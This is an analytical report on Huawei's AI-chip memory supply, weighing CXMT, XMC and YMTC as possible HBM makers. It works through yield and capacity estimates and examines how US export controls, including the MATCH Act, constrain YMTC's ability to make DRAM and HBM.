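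The Ascend 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, and the 950DT has 144 gigabytes at 4 terabytes a second. 东方财富网's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示自研HBM、逻辑堆叠等技术* (2026) reported in November that the 950 series already used the in-house memory.

"In-house" refers to who designed the memory, and a company can design a memory chip without owning a factory that makes it. Downing noted that Huawei was shipping its HBM without a named source.

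The cheaper kind may not be HBM. The research group Epoch AI argues that the 950PR probably uses something closer to low-power DRAM, perhaps made by CXMT. The previous-generation 910C had the same memory capacity and twice the bandwidth, and a purported photograph of the 950PR shows memory modules too far from the processor dies to be HBM. If so, Huawei could be shipping large quantities of what it calls high-bandwidth memory while China still has no HBM in volume.

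The conference paper that Huawei is due to present on 16 February 2027 describes a more ambitious design. Its title lists 4,096 data lines, twice as many as HBM4, along with built-in memory controllers and five layers of bonded wafers. 每经网 found it unclear whether this design is connected to the memory planned for Ascend chips.

Five layers is a sensible height for whole-wafer bonding. The title doesn't specify how the layers are divided, but suppose four are DRAM and the fifth holds the controllers. If 90 percent of dies and 98 percent of bonds are good, as in the earlier illustration, about 61 percent of stacks would work (0.9⁴ × 0.98⁴), compared with 37 percent of eight-high stacks. However, a stack with four DRAM dies would hold half as much data as one with eight.

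### Who makes Huawei's dies

Everyone credited on the paper belongs to Huawei's team in Shenzhen, according to 李. The conference agenda doesn't identify who made the DRAM wafers or who bonded them.

XMC is an obvious candidate for the bonding. It bonded DRAM for UniIC, and a later version of that DRAM had several bonded layers. The UniIC DRAM also had 4,096 data lines, but the match is very weak evidence for XMC because 4,096 is a power of two that any memory designer might choose. CXMT, which now bonds DRAM wafers as well, is another possibility.

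In 2024, sources told the South China Morning Post that Huawei and XMC were developing HBM together. Two packaging companies, JCET and Tongfu Microelectronics, were to join the memory to the processors. Huawei dismissed this as a "rumour", and XMC said, "We have not engaged in any such collaboration". Firms that work with Huawei risk American sanctions, so both had a reason to deny the project even if it existed. But the report relied on anonymous sources, and it is weak evidence that XMC supplies Huawei today.

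The evidence for CXMT is better. CXMT reportedly sent HBM3 samples to Huawei in 2025, has HBM3E in production, and makes plenty of the low-power DRAM that the 950PR may use. But sending samples doesn't mean Huawei ordered any, and the two customers named as testing CXMT's HBM3E were T-Head and Cambricon rather than Huawei.

The Shenzhen memory maker SwaySure is a more speculative candidate. TechRadar relayed claims that Huawei was building and running DRAM factories in a joint venture with SwaySure, but Huawei denies them. it-daily's *China's Memory Manufacturing Push* put the planned capacity of one such plant at 140,000 wafers a month but found no independent confirmation. Even if the plans are real, they are weak evidence of who made the dies in a 2026 chip.

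Some of Huawei's memory is foreign. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, as follows:

| Ascend chips | Number | Assumed memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | DRAM other than HBM |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

These numbers come from a model, not shipping records. XMC appears in the third row because the model assumes its involvement, so the row isn't evidence of a contract. The 240,000 figure also looks high. Epoch AI based it on a 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT, so the chips would need 960,000 working stacks of 24 gigabytes each. It is hard to see where those stacks came from if CXMT only began volume production in November, unless older kinds of HBM made up much of the total.

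Huawei's plans for its next flagship also suggest a shortage. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Huawei told some customers the Ascend 960DT would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and asked some to find the memory themselves. Both Korean firms say they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. A Shenzhen broker put the price of one smuggled HBM3E stack at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. At that price, six stacks would cost about $24,000, more than the roughly $20,000 Epoch AI assumes for a whole 950DT.

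None of these accounts names YMTC itself as the maker of Huawei's DRAM. The case for YMTC depends on XMC and on Huawei's desire for almost any domestic supplier.

### How many chips a production line could supply

Suppose a factory puts 5,000 wafers a month into HBM, and each wafer yields about 640 dies of 100 square millimetres, including defective ones. That is 3.2 million dies a month, enough for 400,000 eight-high stacks before losses. If 30 percent of finished stacks work, the factory has 120,000 a month to sell.

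An eight-high HBM3E stack built from 24-gigabit dies holds 24 gigabytes, so a 144-gigabyte Ascend 950DT would need six stacks, and the line could supply enough memory for 20,000 chips a month. If the dies held only 16 gigabits, each chip would need nine stacks, and the line could supply only about 13,300 chips. Speed is less of a problem, because six stacks would reach 4 terabytes a second if each delivered about 0.67, which is possible even with HBM3.

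The same assumptions give these monthly figures for other amounts of capacity:

| Wafers a month | Stacks before losses | Working stacks at 30% | Ascend 950DTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 (XMC's 2024 plan) | 240,000 | 72,000 | 12,000 |
| 5,000 (hypothetical line) | 400,000 | 120,000 | 20,000 |
| 30,000 (forecast for CXMT, end of 2026) | 2,400,000 | 720,000 | 120,000 |

The last row uses a forecast by Wang and colleagues, who expect CXMT's HBM capacity to grow from about 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to nearly 30,000 at the end of 2026. They assume that the government will press CXMT to make more HBM than it otherwise would. Output may also fall short of capacity, because a new line can take a long time to fill.

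If the forecast is roughly right, Huawei has more to gain from better yields at CXMT than from a small new HBM line at YMTC or XMC. Raising CXMT's stack yield from 30 to 40 percent on 30,000 wafers would add 240,000 working stacks a month, twice the hypothetical line's entire output. A second supplier would still give Huawei some bargaining power and some protection against problems at CXMT. But Huawei could lose out if YMTC and CXMT spread scarce engineers and equipment across two mediocre HBM programmes.

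The example also shows the risk of CXMT handing its wafers to YMTC too early. If the 30 percent were the yield of DRAM dies instead of finished stacks, a maker that tested its dies and stacked only the good ones would still get up to 120,000 stacks. If it bonded eight whole wafers together, all eight dies in a stack would have to be good by chance, and only about 26 of the 400,000 stacks would work (0.3⁸ × 400,000). CXMT's die yield is probably much higher than 30 percent, given how much ordinary DRAM it sells at a profit. But YMTC's whole-wafer method is of little use to CXMT until nearly all the dies on an HBM wafer work.

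### What would show a real partnership

A jointly owned company would be strong evidence. It would appear in China's business registry, where reporters found XMC's HBM factory in 2024, and its stated business and shareholdings might show what each owner was contributing.

A supply contract would be even better evidence. CXMT's shares now trade in Shanghai and YMTC's parent has applied to list there, so a large deal between them should appear in a filing as a major customer, a major supplier or a patent licence. A licence alone would show only that CXMT wanted the right to use YMTC's inventions. If YMTC or XMC regularly bought DRAM wafers, that would be much closer to the arrangement Choi described.

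A teardown could settle the matter without either company's cooperation. Analysts would look for CXMT's markings on the DRAM dies and for copper pads in place of the usual microbumps. Because CXMT has its own bonding line, they would also have to compare the size and layout of those pads with the ones in YMTC's flash.

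## How far equipment limits hold YMTC back

The United States has restricted YMTC's purchases of American chipmaking tools since December 2022. YMTC has kept expanding, and more than half the tools in its third factory reportedly come from Chinese suppliers. Those tools suit flash better than DRAM, which needs finer lithography (printing circuit patterns with light). HBM also needs tools for making TSVs, and American officials have specifically targeted those tools with export controls.

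### The Entity List and the 2024 rule

The US Commerce Department put YMTC and its Japanese subsidiary on the Entity List on 16 December 2022. The department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, cited the risk that YMTC might pass goods on to Huawei or to Hikvision, a surveillance-camera maker (*Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal*, 2022). Anyone selling to YMTC now needs a licence for every item subject to US export rules, including spare parts, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial. The AI-chip designer Cambricon, added the same day, got a stricter entry that also covered some foreign-made goods produced with American technology.

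By 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security had found that Chinese firms were still buying foreign-made tools that depended on American technology or parts. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US jurisdiction to many of these tools. For the most advanced ones, the rule applies to buyers anywhere in China. For a longer list of tools, it applies only to firms with a "Footnote 5" designation on the Entity List, of which there are 16 according to the bureau's slides. YMTC's 2022 entry predates that footnote, but the bureau later added it to some firms already listed, so the 2022 entry doesn't show whether YMTC now has the designation.

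The rule largely exempts tools shipped from allied countries that can impose their own controls, including the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch government began licensing exports of ASML's newer immersion lithography machines in September 2023 and added two older models a year later. Japan began licensing 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023.

Two of the tools covered by the American rule matter specifically for stacked memory. One etches TSVs at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute and with less than 2 percent variation. The other etches away the silicon that still covers the vias after a grinder has thinned the wafer, and corrects for any unevenness the grinder left.

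Other controls affect DRAM of any kind. A smaller memory cell leaves less room for its capacitor, so DRAM makers build the capacitor tall and narrow and line it with an insulator that lets it hold more charge. The rule covers etchers that can cut holes less than 40 nanometres wide and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide, and machines that deposit the insulator in such holes. It also covers some older lithography machines, tools that check how well successive patterns line up, and inspection tools that can find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller.

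The bureau's explanation of the rule does not mention tools for bonding, grinding or polishing wafers, or for plating copper into vias. YMTC still needs a licence to buy American polishing machines, because its Entity List entry covers everything. But the omission leaves more room for foreign suppliers, and the 2024 rule therefore did little to restrict hybrid bonding, the technique YMTC knows best.

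The bureau also changed its definition of advanced DRAM, which had been based on an 18-nanometre limit for the smallest feature size (F). As of December 2024, a chip counted as advanced if its memory cell was smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres (1,900 square nanometres). A standard 6F² cell falls below that when F is under 17.8 nanometres, close to the old limit. A 4F² cell, which uses vertical transistors, does so when F is under 21.8 nanometres, so a maker can no longer avoid the controls by switching to that design.

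A chip or stack also counted as advanced if it held more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. The bureau divides a stack's total capacity by its footprint. A stack of eight 24-gigabit dies with a footprint of 100 square millimetres would hold 1.92 gigabits per square millimetre, nearly seven times the limit. The limit could matter to a partner that isn't on the Entity List, because making HBM would bring its factory under the stricter rules for advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) amended the rule a month later, so the current thresholds may differ.

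The Pentagon put YMTC on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2024. That list mainly restricts what the American military can buy and does not stop anyone from selling tools to YMTC.

### The MATCH Act

The Trump administration has been reluctant to tighten these controls. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* dates the last substantive update to the rules on chipmaking tools to December 2024. Members of Congress responded on 2 April 2026 with the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware).

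As introduced, the bill would ban exports to China of immersion lithography machines and of cryogenic etchers, which cut deep holes in very cold wafers. It would also prohibit servicing at advanced Chinese factories, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). YMTC is one of five Chinese firms the bill would restrict by name. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* explained that allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before Washington extended its own rules to their companies. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identified the main targets as ASML and its Japanese competitors Nikon and Canon.

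The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). By then the sponsor had offered a replacement text, so descriptions from early April may differ from the version Congress eventually votes on.

The MATCH Act's best chance of becoming law is now the defence bill that Congress passes every year. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by Senator Banks's office, reported that senators planned to add the act and two bills on AI chips to their version. Beijing denounced the plan (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Dutch government also objected, arguing that the MATCH Act went too far and would hurt European industry (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

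On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and that the final text could appear within days. As of 5 December the MATCH Act was not law. It looks likely to get into the defence bill in some form, but the servicing ban, the provision that could hurt YMTC's existing factories most, might still change.

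### Why DRAM needs finer lithography

A flash maker can fit more data on a chip by adding layers of cells. It prints one pattern of holes and etches them through the layers, so going from 128 layers to 256 roughly doubles the capacity without finer printing. DRAM cells sit side by side, so fitting twice as many in the same space requires halving the area of each one. For a 6F² cell, that means reducing F from 18 nanometres to about 12.7 (18 ÷ √2). A DRAM maker must also line up several very fine patterns on top of one another, and a small error can disconnect a cell.

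Immersion machines project ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres through a film of water. Even with a perfect process, the narrowest lines they can print side by side in one exposure are about 36 nanometres wide (0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, where 1.35 describes the lens's light-gathering power). Chipmakers get finer lines by exposing the wafer again with the pattern shifted, or by growing thin films on the sides of the printed lines and using those films as a new pattern. Doubling the number of lines lowers the limit to about 18 nanometres, and quadrupling it lowers the limit to about 9.

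CXMT has used quadruple patterning to reach a fifth-generation, 12-nanometre-class DRAM process with 50 percent more capacity per die, according to *China's CXMT hits 12nm-class DRAM milestone* (Shilov, 2026). This is good evidence that a Chinese company can make modern DRAM without the extreme-ultraviolet machines that China has never been able to buy. It is weaker evidence about YMTC, since CXMT has been making DRAM for much longer. CXMT's lithography machines were also almost certainly imported, because Chinese immersion machines are hardly used in production. Each extra round of patterning also adds time, more etching and deposition, and another opportunity for defects.

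YMTC's bonding experience could help a little here. A 4F² cell with F at 18 nanometres takes up the same area as a 6F² cell with F at 14.7, so a maker that can bond its control circuits underneath vertical transistors can reach the same density with coarser lithography. But it first has to make those transistors, which is a hard etching and deposition problem.

### The tools for each step

The table lists the main suppliers for each production step, and whether the bureau's explanation of the 2024 rule describes a tool for it.

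| Step | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese suppliers | In the 2024 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML, Nikon | SMEE, Yuliangsheng | Yes |
| Capacitor etching | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | AMEC, Naura | Yes |
| TSV etching | Lam Research, SPTS | AMEC, Naura | Yes |
| Insulator deposition | Tokyo Electron, ASM International | Naura, Piotech | Yes |
| Copper filling | Applied Materials, Lam Research | ACM Research (Shanghai) | No |
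| Polishing | Applied Materials, Ebara | Hwatsing | No |
| Grinding | Disco, Tokyo Seimitsu | Hwatsing | No |
| Wafer bonding | EV Group, Tokyo Electron | Piotech | No |
| Inspection | KLA, Hitachi High-Tech | Skyverse, Jingce | Yes |
| Electrical testing | Advantest, Teradyne | Jingzhida | No |

A company's presence in the Chinese column doesn't mean that its tools are good enough for HBM. Some of the better evidence is for etching. According to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold*, AMEC launched an etcher for deep, narrow holes in 2015, and Naura supplies etchers for flash with more than 300 layers. Those are demanding jobs, but they don't show that the same machines can etch holes for DRAM capacitors, which are much narrower than those in flash. TSVs require a third kind of hole, several micrometres wide and etched through silicon instead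 of stacked films.

Analysts cited in the same article estimate that Chinese suppliers can meet about half of the country's needs for equipment used in cleaning and in removing photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography. Chinese lithography equipment is much further behind. SMEE's machine can nominally make 28-nanometre chips, but factories have barely used it in production. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, began testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng in late 2025. Tom's Hardware considered that machine years away from volume manufacturing.

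Equipment limits probably affect bonding least, because YMTC already runs bonders and polishers in volume. Grinding and testing are harder to judge, since a DRAM stack requires much more of both than Xtacking does.

### Where the limits bind

YMTC relies heavily on imported immersion machines, which need parts, repairs and software updates for years after purchase. The 2024 rule also covers software keys, the codes that unlock or renew a tool's software. If supplying the software to a listed firm would require a licence, so does renewing the key, even if the firm has used that software before. A ban on servicing by ASML and the Japanese suppliers would be much worse, because YMTC couldn't replace their engineers with Chinese ones who know the machines equally well.

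New tools can also lower yields. If a factory replaced the tools at 100 steps and each replacement spoiled 0.1 percent more of the dies, the factory would lose about 10 percent of its output (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). Engineers usually reduce such losses with practice, but YMTC would be doing this while learning to make DRAM, so it might struggle to tell whether the tool or the design caused a bad wafer. Tom's Hardware reported that YMTC's fourth and fifth factories depend on acceptable yields at its third.

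Import limits also make it harder for YMTC to add DRAM without giving up some profitable flash production, because it can't simply buy more lithography machines and make both. A DRAM wafer would probably need more lithography time than a flash wafer, because more of its patterns are fine enough to require several rounds of lithography.

### What "more than half" leaves out

YMTC's third factory is the best evidence that the company can work around the controls. Three people told Reuters that more than 50 percent of the factory's tools came from China. Beijing reportedly wants at least half the equipment in every new chip factory to be Chinese, and officials have been rejecting applications whose purchasing documents don't show this. They make exceptions for advanced production lines when no Chinese equipment is available.

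The reported figure could refer to the number of tools or to their value, and the difference may be large. For example, a factory might have 10 lithography machines at $60 million each and 90 other tools at $5 million each. If 60 of the other tools were Chinese, the Chinese share would be 60 percent by number but only 29 percent by value ($300 million out of $1,050 million). These prices are illustrative, but lithography machines cost far more than most other tools. A company that needs government approval also has a reason to use whichever measure gives the higher Chinese share.

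Even a high domestic share by value wouldn't show that YMTC could run the factory without imports, since one missing tool can stop the whole line. A 50 percent share is also easier to reach in a factory that mostly makes flash than in one that makes DRAM, because flash relies more on etching and deposition, where Chinese suppliers are stronger. The figure shows real progress for YMTC's flash business but is much less informative about the part of the factory that might make DRAM.

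YMTC has the money to pay suppliers to improve their tools, and the suppliers can test those tools in its factories. This could work fairly quickly for polishing or cleaning tools. An immersion lithography machine is a far bigger project, and YMTC's money alone seems unlikely to produce a reliable one before the end of the decade.

### Which limits are specific to HBM

Lithography, capacitor etching, insulator deposition and fine inspection limit any new DRAM line, including one for HBM. Lithography is the most serious limit because YMTC has no Chinese machine ready to replace its imports. YMTC would avoid these problems if it bought finished DRAM wafers from CXMT, but CXMT would still face them.

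HBM adds TSV etching, copper filling, extreme thinning and the testing of partly built stacks. The controls restrict TSV tools, but a small HBM line needs few of them. A via 50 micrometres deep and 5 micrometres wide just meets the rule's 10:1 threshold. Etching it at 7 micrometres a minute takes about seven minutes, so a single chamber working half the time could process around 3,000 wafers a month, as many as XMC planned for in 2024.

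XMC also started buying equipment before the December 2024 rule, and Tom's Hardware reported that the company was developing its own TSV process. So a lack of TSV etchers probably won't stop YMTC's group from making HBM in small quantities. Getting good yields from the whole sequence of etching, filling, grinding and stacking will be harder, and the group has published no evidence that it can do this.
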